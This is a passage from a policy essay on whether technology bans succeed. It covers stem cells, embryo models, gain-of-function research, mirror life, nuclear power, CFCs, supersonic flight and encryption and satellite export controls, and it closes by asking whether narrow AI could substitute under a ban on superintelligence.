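Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University found a substitute for embryonic stem cells. In 2006 his team turned ordinary mouse cells back into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. In November 2007 his team and James Thomson's team in Wisconsin announced on the same day that they had done this with human cells. Yamanaka called the new cells induced pluripotent stem cells, pluripotent meaning that they can become any type of cell in the body. Making them does not require destroying embryos, which removes the objection for people opposed to embryonic stem cell research on that ground alone.

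The White House quickly took some credit. *Bush hails skin cell-stem cell findings* (2007) quotes a spokeswoman who said that Bush was encouraging science "within ethical boundaries" by avoiding techniques that destroy life and supporting alternatives.

Bush's limit probably did not start Yamanaka's work. In the Los Angeles Times' *Reverting cells to their embryonic state, without the embryos* (2010), Yamanaka traced his interest to 2000, the year before the American policy. Japan's own guidelines on human embryonic stem cells also came later, in September 2001, according to *Review of the Oscillation of Research Regulations for Bioethics*. As with Pakistan's centrifuges, the second route was already under way when a government restricted the first.

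His reasons were partly moral and partly about his career. BioEdge's *Ethics sparked stem cell discovery* repeats his story of looking at embryos through a microscope in a friend's fertility clinic around 1999, and being struck by how little they differed from his daughters. He decided there had to be another way. According to an account from Arizona State University, he also wanted to attract ambitious graduate students who would otherwise have joined more established laboratories.

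Yamanaka (2009) recalled that few teams were trying to return adult cells to an embryonic state when he began, because most laboratories were working on turning embryonic cells into useful tissue. This fits Gans's model, in which too many scientists choose whichever line of research is ahead. A newcomer to the neglected line had a better chance of finding something important, and perhaps of recruiting good students.

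Moral objections to embryo research therefore seem to have led to the restrictions and, separately, to the embryo-free alternative. The restrictions may still have helped by making such a method more valuable. *Can opposition to research spur innovation?*, a commentary published after the discovery, discusses this possibility. But most of the scientists who would have benefited from that incentive thought the restrictions had done harm.

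Thomson, who was one of them, said in CBS News' *Bush And The Stem Cells* that the political controversy had "set the field back four or five years." In *Standing in the Way of Stem Cell Research*, Leshner and Thomson wrote that both teams had depended entirely on earlier work with embryonic stem cells. Scientists had to learn what embryonic cells were like before they could make other cells resemble them. Thomson had an interest in making these claims, and his figure of four or five years is an impression rather than a measurement, but the teams' dependence on the earlier work is hard to dispute.

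It also means that a government may not be able to close one line of research safely, even when another leads to the same place. Two of the invented research lines from earlier, the leader and the runner-up, have success rates of 0.10 and 0.04 a year. If they are independent, closing the leader lengthens the average wait for a success from about 7 years to 25. If the runner-up relies on findings from the leader, and its rate falls to 0.02 without them, the wait becomes 50 years.

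*Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS cell research* (Conger, 2011) describes a study by researchers at Stanford, the Mayo Clinic and the University of Michigan that reached a similar conclusion. Even after the discovery of induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, the researchers expected that cutting off federal money for embryonic stem cell research would seriously harm iPS cell research.

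Induced cells, the substitute, have since gained ground without a ban. President Obama lifted Bush's limit in 2009, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then approved 503 lines of embryonic cells. But laboratories submitted fewer new ones over time, and NIH last approved one in December 2023. Spending on embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while spending on induced cells has kept rising, according to NIH (2026).

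In January 2026 the agency paused approval of new embryonic lines while it considered how far other methods could replace them. Scientists can keep using the lines it had already approved. The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that embryonic cells remain essential. The pause will probably do less damage than the 2001 limit did, since scientists now have hundreds of approved lines and an alternative to embryonic cells, but the society's objection suggests that the alternative can't yet fully replace them.

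The same month, the NIH stopped funding research that uses tissue from aborted fetuses. Its spending on such research had already fallen from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million in 2024, according to HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), even though the Biden administration removed the first Trump administration's 2019 restrictions in 2021. Better alternatives may explain the decline. Scientists may also have stayed away because they expected a later president to bring the restrictions back.

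### Embryo models and the 14-day limit

Many countries that allow research on human embryos forbid scientists to grow them past 14 days. At about that age the embryo shows the first sign of the body's main axis and can no longer split into twins. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990.

Scientists obeyed the rule for decades, but their compliance is weak evidence of whether such rules work. Until researchers came close to the limit in 2016, nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to break the rule, so scientists lost nothing by complying.

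By the time the limit began to matter, scientists were also developing ways to grow stem cells into structures that resemble an early embryo, without any egg or sperm. Many of the older rules were written for embryos made by fertilisation and didn't clearly cover these embryo models.

*Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* points out that a model of only one part of development raises no special moral problem, even for people who value embryos highly. But some researchers want a complete model that nobody could tell apart from a fertilised embryo. If they succeed, a law that mentions only fertilisation would forbid growing the fertilised embryo beyond 14 days but allow it for the model. Scientists can also make these models from induced cells, so the method that Yamanaka developed to avoid destroying embryos may eventually produce something very like an embryo.

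The ISSCR's guidelines for this research, revised in 2021 and 2025, aren't law but influence funders, journals and universities. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, welcome the latest version as a clearer framework but describe several remaining problems. One is that researchers may divide the work of building a more complete model among several projects, so that specialist reviewers see it late. Another is that it is unclear where an embryo model ends and a model of a single structure or stage begins.

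This can happen without anyone trying to evade the rules. A scientist with a good medical reason for each component could work towards a complete model through projects that are each unobjectionable. Reviewers would need to consider what the projects could produce together, which is much harder than checking compliance with a 14-day limit.

### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

The United States has twice used its control of research money to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new abilities. Some of these experiments test whether a virus could become deadlier or spread more easily. The results might help people prepare for a pandemic, but a laboratory accident could start one.

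In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in this way, and asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. Vaccine development and monitoring of natural outbreaks could continue, and officials let some of the affected projects resume before the pause ended. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

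President Trump's executive order of May 2025 was broader. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries where the government considered oversight inadequate, and suspended funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. The order defined the research by the dangerous results an experiment might have, rather than by naming three viruses, so scientists could no longer avoid the restriction by choosing a different virus. But officials had to predict the results of experiments that nobody had done.

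The method Furman and colleagues used for stem cells would be difficult to apply here. Few laboratories do this work, so there are few papers to count, and virologists disagree about which experiments belong in the category. A scientist can also redesign a project so that it falls just outside the definition, which would make it hard to tell whether the pause had prevented anything.

Even a good count of experiments could mislead us about the risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that laboratories carry out 100 risky experiments a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious accident. That makes 0.1 expected accidents a year. A pause that stops 40 of the experiments reduces expected accidents to 0.06. But if ten of the 40 move to a laboratory that is five times as dangerous, the figure rises to 0.11, which is higher than before the pause even though 30 fewer experiments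 take place. The danger of the remaining route matters as much here as it did for people who switched from OxyContin to heroin.

If the experiments stay stopped, however, each one not run means one less chance of an accident. That doesn't help if somebody publishes a result that others could use to make a more dangerous virus.

### Cloning and embryo editing

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many governments soon banned reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. Japan did so in 2000. Nobody has yet produced a verified human clone, although scientists have cloned many other mammals and companies sell cloned pets and livestock.

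The law against human cloning was probably fairly easy to enforce. Attempts to clone animals often fail, and the animals that are born sometimes have serious defects. Few doctors would want to be responsible for such defects in a child. People who can't have children also have other choices, including fertility treatment and donated eggs or sperm, so only a small number of them would pay for a clone.

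For a while, researchers had a more respectable reason to improve the technique, because they hoped to clone embryos from patients and take stem cells that matched the patients' bodies. Hwang Woo-suk, a South Korean scientist, claimed to have done this, which worried Americans who thought their country's restrictions were holding them back. His claim turned out to be fraudulent. Induced stem cells later offered matching cells without a cloned embryo, which removed much of the medical motive for this research. This may have slowed progress in medical cloning that would have made reproductive cloning easier.

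Embryo editing changes an embryo's genes, and the child can pass those changes on to later generations. Most countries with rules on embryo editing forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Companies have still raised money since then to develop embryo editing.

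The tools for heritable gene editing come from a large adjacent field, since doctors can lawfully edit a patient's cells as long as the changes aren't inherited. An adjacent field isn't enough on its own, because animal cloning also supports an industry and hasn't led to human clones. The size of the possible market seems more important. Far more parents might pay to protect a child from disease, or to give it some advantage, than would pay for a genetic copy of someone.

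For most inherited diseases, parents can already have several embryos tested and choose one without the harmful gene, so only a few couples would medically need embryo editing. A ban on editing that still let companies sell this testing would therefore remove little of the medical value. It would do less to discourage a company that hopes to sell genetic improvements, because choosing among a handful of embryos can offer only what the parents' own genes provide.

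### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

Early enthusiasts thought mirror organisms would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that Ed Regis and George Church, in *Regenesis*, hoped such organisms could serve industry without infecting ordinary life or catching its diseases. The scientists who warned about mirror life in *Science* in 2024 feared that this separation from ordinary life could make it dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria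 in check might be unable to digest it, so one that escaped and could feed itself might spread with nothing to stop it.

Some steps towards mirror life have commercial uses of their own. The body breaks down mirror-image molecules slowly, which could make them good medicines. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a Japanese symposium where one speaker presented estimates of what such drugs and new materials might be worth.

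Most of that money is in the molecules, and a company can sell a mirror-image drug without owning a mirror bacterium. Biologists could therefore give up the self-copying organism and keep most of the products, much as the Foresight Institute proposed for nanotechnology. But the same speaker argued that mirror life would greatly speed up the development of these products, so there would still be some profit in creating it. Researchers who find better ways to make mirror molecules also bring the organism closer, whether or not they intend to.

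Scientists are now debating how early in the process to stop. If a law forbids only the finished organism, companies lose little, but by then the last step may be short enough for one laboratory to take before anyone notices. Restricting earlier steps would give more warning but would also block some useful medicines. Companies with money at stake would oppose it, as did the makers of cold tablets who persuaded the DEA to exempt their product.

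Former members of an American government biosecurity advisory board suggest examining proposed experiments one at a time. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, they apply questions they first developed for gain-of-function research, including whether the work addresses a problem that people need to solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. A mirror-image medicine might pass that test, but it is hard to see how a whole mirror bacterium would, at least while its main attraction is cheaper production. The former board members also admit that well-informed people often disagreed about gain-of-function research because they valued the risks and benefits differently.

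Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. Earlier that year, Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting whose record states: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being." Regulators who wait for direct evidence of those risks would therefore not act until somebody had made the organism.

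*The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that researchers have so far made some mirror components but no working bacterium, so no company would lose an existing product if they stopped short of one now. By contrast, American stem cell scientists already had the cells in 2001, and universities, donors and biotechnology companies were ready to pay for the work that the government wouldn't fund.

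## Have profitable technologies ever been held back?

Nobody makes money from mirror bacteria yet, but the argument against partial bans is about profitable technologies. If restraint always fails when there is money to be made, there should be no cases in which somebody could have earned a great deal from a technology but didn't pursue it.

AI Impacts has looked for cases of profitable technologies being held back in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A technology qualifies if someone might have expected to gain substantial value from it, but held back because of harm that wouldn't directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger wrote up three cases in 2023. The table gives the main points of his case studies and the estimates of lost value from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

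| Technology | Estimated value given up | What mainly held it back | Who could have collected the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans in some countries, regulation in others | Power companies, in part |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and activists | Hardly anyone |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics review boards | Vaccine makers, in part |

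The project was a search for cases of restraint, so its results can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. But even one good case would refute the claim that it never does.

### Nuclear power

Countries with similar technology made very different choices about nuclear power. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them. France gets 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany's government decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

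The United States never decided to give up nuclear power, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety rules, sometimes while builders were halfway through a plant. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Companies finished none of the reactors they started between 1978 and 2013.

Regulation and poor economics are hard to separate here, because the regulation caused much of the poor economics. Heninger estimated that moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year (800 million megawatt-hours at $20 each) and prevent around 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The $20 saving assumes much lower building costs than American companies face today, but the assumption isn't absurd, because South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American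 cost. Even with those lower building costs, nuclear power would save hardly any money compared with natural gas, which has become very cheap in the United States. Gas might therefore have kept new reactors from being built in recent years even without the regulation.

AI Impacts isn't sure why the rules became so strict. The regulator may have had no reason to care whether anyone built a plant, or activists may have pushed for strict rules to stop construction.

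The role of politics is clearer in Germany and Italy. Heninger cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year. Voters and politicians accepted this large net loss, and no company secretly opened a reactor for profit.

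Customers, however, lost very little, because they still had electricity. Some of it came from coal, which kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, compared with 0.03 for nuclear power. People will put up with a ban if they can buy a substitute, even if the substitute is more dangerous.

### Benefits that nobody could sell

The sums for geoengineering are far larger, but they are a poorer guide to profit because the trillions in the table are benefits to the whole world. The usual proposal is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight, which might cost $1–10 billion a year. In the project's geoengineering study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger considered who might pay. A large country might gain around $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less. Oil companies might keep their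 market longer, but they would risk a public backlash, and Heninger thought their net gain would be marginal.

No treaty clearly forbids geoengineering. For decades, scientists avoided even writing about it, and journals published only one or two papers a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a journal editor and prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Outdoor research remained very difficult. Between 2010 and early 2023, scientists tried twice to arrange experiments in the upper atmosphere, but neither took place. Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes geoengineering as a whole as still limited to computer models and a handful of small outdoor experiments.

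Governments won't use the technique until someone shows it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that might show this. This has restrained its use very effectively, but there was little profit motive to overcome.

In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers who have received a vaccine, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The method is legal, but ethics boards must approve each trial. The board gets the blame if a volunteer dies, while the researchers get most of the credit if a vaccine arrives early. Despite 38,000 offers to volunteer, nobody ran a COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

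Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimated that faster challenge trials could have brought the COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. This assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but he says preparation takes at least eight months. Scientists identified the virus only in January, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when the ordinary trials finished. He also considered skipping most of the preparation by exposing volunteers directly to sick people, which might have saved six months, but he called that very speculative.

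Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit from a two-month head start. AI Impacts was less sure in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, its summary of the lessons from all three cases, because demand for vaccines wasn't changing that quickly. The companies also had a respectable alternative in ordinary trials. Challenge trials are still used, though rarely. PharmaVoice reports about 30 new ones a year, or 2% of all infectious-disease trials. Lindert, Mann and colleagues (2025) tested a flu vaccine this way in *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine*.

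AI Impacts concluded that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when they support enforced rules, and that scientists have the most influence early on. But it said the biggest reason to doubt its cases was uncertainty about who could have captured the value. That seems right, since nuclear power is the only one of the three cases in which companies had an established business to lose.

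### How a ban can shrink the prize

Banning a drug can leave more money for the suppliers who remain. A technology that takes years to develop is more likely to lose money when it becomes illegal, even if the police never catch anyone.

The most obvious loss for a company developing a banned technology is the legal market. Hospitals, airlines and power companies buy openly and keep accounts, so very few of them will buy something illegal. Large investors such as pension funds also stay away, insurers won't cover the work, and the company can't advertise for engineers.

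The investors who remain want a much higher return for the risk. Suppose a project will pay $1 billion in ten years. That payment is worth $386 million today to an investor who wants 10% a year, but only $73 million to one who wants 30%. If the research costs $200 million, a ban that raises the required return from 10% to 30% turns a good investment into a bad one, even though the expected payment hasn't changed. The effect is largest for projects with a long wait between spending the money and getting it back. It is small for a drug dealer who buys a batch and sells it within a month.

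A ban on use can also slow development. Many products become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, five doublings bring it to 33% of the original. If a ban stops sales after the first doubling, the cost stays at 80%, and the technology permanently looks uncompetitive. AI Impacts thinks something like this happened to nuclear power from about 1970, because companies that built fewer plants also learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

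None of this helps much if a lawful route to the same capability remains, because investors and insurers can follow researchers to it. Nor does it do much to stop a government that funds the work itself.

### Faster than sound

The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land is sometimes cited as a law that destroyed a market. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States. The agency recounts in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that it wanted to protect people from the booms and had no objection to the speed itself, but that researchers couldn't say how loud a boom would be acceptable.

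The ban closed the market for supersonic flights over land, but engineers could still study supersonic flight. Companies could apply for permission to make test flights, and they could fly at full speed over the ocean.

Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, suffered from this and similar limits in Europe. Blick's *Concorde-Erbe* (2026) says these limits left it with little more than the routes from London and Paris to New York, and that production ended in 1979 after 16 aircraft. Airlines retired the last Concordes in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them.

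Perhaps supersonic airliners were too expensive. In the Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again*, Madsen Pirie points out that airlines could always fly supersonic over the Atlantic, and that London to New York is the most lucrative route. Yet Boeing and Airbus are still staying out of the market. The American company Boom is developing an airliner called Overture, but couldn't find an established manufacturer to build its engines. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and three others weren't interested, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). Boom is now building its own engine and hopes to pay for the airliner partly by selling power turbines to AI data centres. It has 130 orders and pre-orders, but has admitted that Overture may arrive a year or two after its 2029 target.

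The ban and the high cost are partly linked, though, because a ban that reduces sales spreads the development cost over fewer aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airliner costs $15 billion to develop. That adds $50 million to the cost of each aircraft if airlines buy 300, but $200 million if the ban leaves enough routes for only 75. Rolls-Royce also left while the ban was still firmly in place, so its departure doesn't show what engine makers would have done without it. The ban probably made supersonic travel a worse business, but Concorde's difficulties on the best route in the world suggest that it wouldn't have been a very good one anyway.

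In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days (Federal Register, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, 2025). The agency missed its December deadline and didn't publish a proposal until July 2026, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at ground level stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot. A pilot can achieve this by flying at speeds and altitudes where the atmosphere bends the shock waves back up before they reach the ground. A test aircraft from the company Boom did this in 2025. According to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026), the House of Representatives has passed a similar bill, and the FAA aims to finish its rules by mid-2027.

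The old rule prohibited supersonic flight over land because the FAA couldn't measure or control the harm from sonic booms well enough. The new rule would allow supersonic flight as long as it doesn't cause that harm. However, Overture is meant to cruise at 1.7 times the speed of sound and could reach only about 1.3 over land without an audible boom, so part of the market would stay closed.

### The gases that damaged the ozone layer

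Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the clearest case of a profitable product that governments banned almost everywhere. Companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam because they were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and soon afterward they agreed to phase CFCs out completely.

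CFC producers had resisted regulation for years. DuPont, the largest, reduced its research on replacements in the early 1980s, when new limits seemed unlikely, because customers had no reason to pay more for a different chemical. As limits became likely, it supported an international agreement in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It did so partly because the evidence of damage was by then much stronger. But the large chemical companies were also best able to make the replacements, which would sell only if nobody could undercut them with CFCs, so the ban gave them a new market to replace the old one. Some customers stopped using this family of chemicals entirely, for example by using different gases in spray cans.

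Some of the first replacements for CFCs were also harmful. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs do, so governments agreed in 1992 to phase them out as well. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are too, so the switch still helped the climate, but demand for cooling was growing quickly. In 2016 governments amended the protocol again to reduce HFCs. The protocol has worked partly because its members could keep changing it.

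There was also cheating. The atmospheric scientist Matthew Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that since 2010 the protocol has allowed essentially no new CFC production for uses that release the gas. Some CFC-11 still leaks from old foam and equipment, but the amount in the atmosphere should have been falling at a steady or increasing rate. Instead, the fall slowed. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. They cautioned that changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise, but thought somebody was probably making the chemical in secret.

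It took another year to find out where the CFC-11 was coming from. Monitoring stations on the Japanese island of Hateruma and at Gosan in South Korea had recorded bursts of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over them, and the bursts had grown since 2012. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used weather data to trace that air to its source. The emissions came mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounts for 40 to 60% of the global rise. The rest may have come from places with no station nearby, a gap in the network that the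 researchers warned about in The Conversation (2019).

The atmospheric measurements couldn't identify the industry responsible, but journalists and environmental investigators had found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories. Between 2018 and 2019 global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China also fell substantially. But much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still inside buildings and equipment, and it will leak out over decades. By 2020 the secret production may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to that stock, or two to fourteen years' worth of emissions at the 2019 rate.

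The ban on CFC-11 was successful and good replacements existed, but some manufacturers still had a reason to cheat, presumably because CFC-11 was cheaper or easier for them to use. The remaining incentive was fairly small, though. The industry body EFCTC said the extra emissions added about 1% to the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and wouldn't significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery even if they continued at that level. EFCTC represents companies that make replacement gases, but later scientific assessments also expected no major effect from the emissions observed so far.

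### Could narrow AI be a harmless substitute?

A ban is weaker when another route leads to the same harm, as the new precursor did for methamphetamine. A harmless substitute makes a ban stronger because it reduces demand for the banned product. Spray cans could use a different gas, for example, so customers who would otherwise have paid for illegal CFCs didn't need them.

For a ban on superintelligence, the obvious substitute is narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or reading X-rays. A drug company wants new medicines and doesn't particularly need a system that also outperforms people at diplomacy and war. If most customers are like this, AI companies could earn a great deal legally, and investors would have somewhere else to put their money. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposed halt would allow many such products. Like the makers of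 CFC replacements, companies with good narrow products might come to support a ban that held back competitors building more general systems.

One of the main attractions of a general system is that a customer doesn't need a separate product for every task. An employer who hopes to automate a whole department, including work nobody has thought of yet, may find a collection of narrow systems a poor replacement. Governments that want an advantage over their rivals may be even less satisfied with narrow systems.

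Like HCFCs, narrow AI might also be a substitute that still does harm. Its profits could pay for better chips and training methods, which would make a dangerous general system easier to build later. A program that only writes software is narrow in one sense, but AI researchers can use it to speed up their own work. AI Impacts was unsure whether selling verifiably safe systems would provide the gains that developers need to create dangerous ones. It also noted that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power station under construction is easy to recognise.

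Heninger is more hopeful. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, he argued that regulation could stop AI much as it stopped new American reactors, while the rest of society carried on more or less normally. One reader replied that historical analogies can't account for unprecedented change. That worry is reasonable here because narrow AI products may well help people build general AI, whereas coal, an alternative to nuclear power, never helped anyone design a better reactor.

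Narrow systems could probably meet much of today's demand, but they seem least adequate for the customers who would pay most for superintelligence. If a ban relied on narrow systems, legislators would have to specify which products remain lawful and revise that list, as governments did with HCFCs, when a permitted product turned out to bring superintelligence closer.

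## Does the work move abroad when one country forbids it?

Customers who can't buy a banned product at home may be able to order it from abroad, and the people who made it may find jobs there. How easily this happens depends on what the work needs. A programmer can write the same code in Toronto as in Seattle, but a chip factory takes years to build and needs machines that only a handful of companies supply. Investors can send money abroad quickly, but they still want courts that will enforce contracts and customers who can pay.

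The work can move abroad without anyone emigrating. Foreign companies that already have the skills can expand when their rivals withdraw, much as foreign laboratories continued stem cell research after the United States limited funding for it.

Much of the evidence comes from export controls, which let companies make a product at home but stop them from selling it to certain foreigners. These controls are narrower than bans, but they still help to show whether a ban would move work abroad, because foreigners who could quickly replace an American product could presumably also have done so if the United States had banned it altogether.

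### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States had long treated it as a munition, so anyone exporting strong encryption needed the government's permission. By the 1990s, banks and software companies needed encryption for business on the Internet, but American companies often had to sell foreigners a weaker version of their programs.

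Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper has to try. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977, uses a 56-bit key. A stronger version, Triple DES, has an effective key length of at least 112 bits, so trying every key takes about 72 million billion times as long.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than DES. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

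Brokat, a German firm that had hardly existed four years earlier, gained from the controls. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers, then sold them other software as well. It ended up with half of the European market for Internet banking, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. American companies could therefore lose a whole contract because of one weak component.

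The survey is better evidence that foreigners could make strong encryption than that American controls caused them to. The Internet was growing so quickly that the number of products would have risen anyway, and Hoffman and colleagues said that explaining the increase would take more economic research. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products also doesn't measure how many people used them. A 1996 government study had found that American software still dominated the world market.

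American officials hadn't expected to stop encryption for good. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says one of their two main aims was to delay its spread, and that senior intelligence officials accepted they would gradually lose some of their ability to listen in. The controls may have delayed it for some years. According to the 1996 government study, they might have discouraged American companies from putting better security into ordinary software. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, so this could have delayed strong encryption for millions of people, including Americans, even while specialists could buy it from Germany.

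The controls also faced free-speech challenges in court under the First Amendment, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* discusses the rulings. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, objected that the rules kept him from teaching foreign students about encryption software. Both argued that source code, the text that programmers write, is a form of speech.

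A federal court in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996. An appeals court also ruled for him in 1999, but withdrew its decision so that it could rehear the case. Another appeals court agreed with Junger in 2000, but sent his case back to a lower court because the government had meanwhile changed the rules. Neither case produced a final judgment striking down the controls, although people often say that the two cases ended them.

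The new rules came out on 14 January 2000 and made encryption much easier to export. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government would still review products before sale, require reports afterwards, and decide whether to allow sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern.

Encryption was about as easy to move abroad as a technology can be. The mathematics was in published papers, a competent programmer needed only an ordinary computer, copying the software cost nothing, and American companies controlled nothing that developers elsewhere needed.

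### Satellites on the munitions list

Satellites are much harder to make than software, but several European companies already knew how to make them. In March 1999, the State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (ITAR) put commercial communications satellites on the American munitions list. Congress had ordered the change because it feared that American satellite companies were helping China improve its rockets.

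American manufacturers soon lost market share. Mowry's trade magazine column *Common Ground* (2000) reported that they had won 75% of the world's contracts for large commercial satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000. Companies order so few of these satellites that a few contracts can change the share a lot. Figures for longer periods show a smaller fall. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study in which the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. The Space Review reports a fall from 83% to 50%.

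European companies started to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no American parts covered by the rules. These satellites were also attractive because customers could launch them cheaply on China's Long March rockets. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) described European companies preparing to take more of the market, partly by building up manufacturing in China.

It is hard to say how much of the decline in the American share the new rules caused. The Space Review argued that they played a significant part but couldn't explain all of it. European companies might have improved anyway. The world market was also shrinking, but that would by itself reduce the American share only if the customers who usually bought American cut their orders most. The best evidence that the rules contributed is that Chinese operators, whom they affected most, stopped buying satellites subject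 to them and bought European ones.

But Congress had changed the rules to keep American expertise away from Chinese rocket engineers, not to protect market share, and sales figures don't show whether it succeeded. By 2011, the State and Defense departments had concluded in a preliminary report to Congress that commercial communications satellites could, under certain conditions, leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The strict treatment lasted about 15 years, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

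### AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Work on these chips is much harder to move abroad than work on encryption, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones and very few factories can make them. The United States also restricts exports of the machines that a Chinese company would need to build such a factory.

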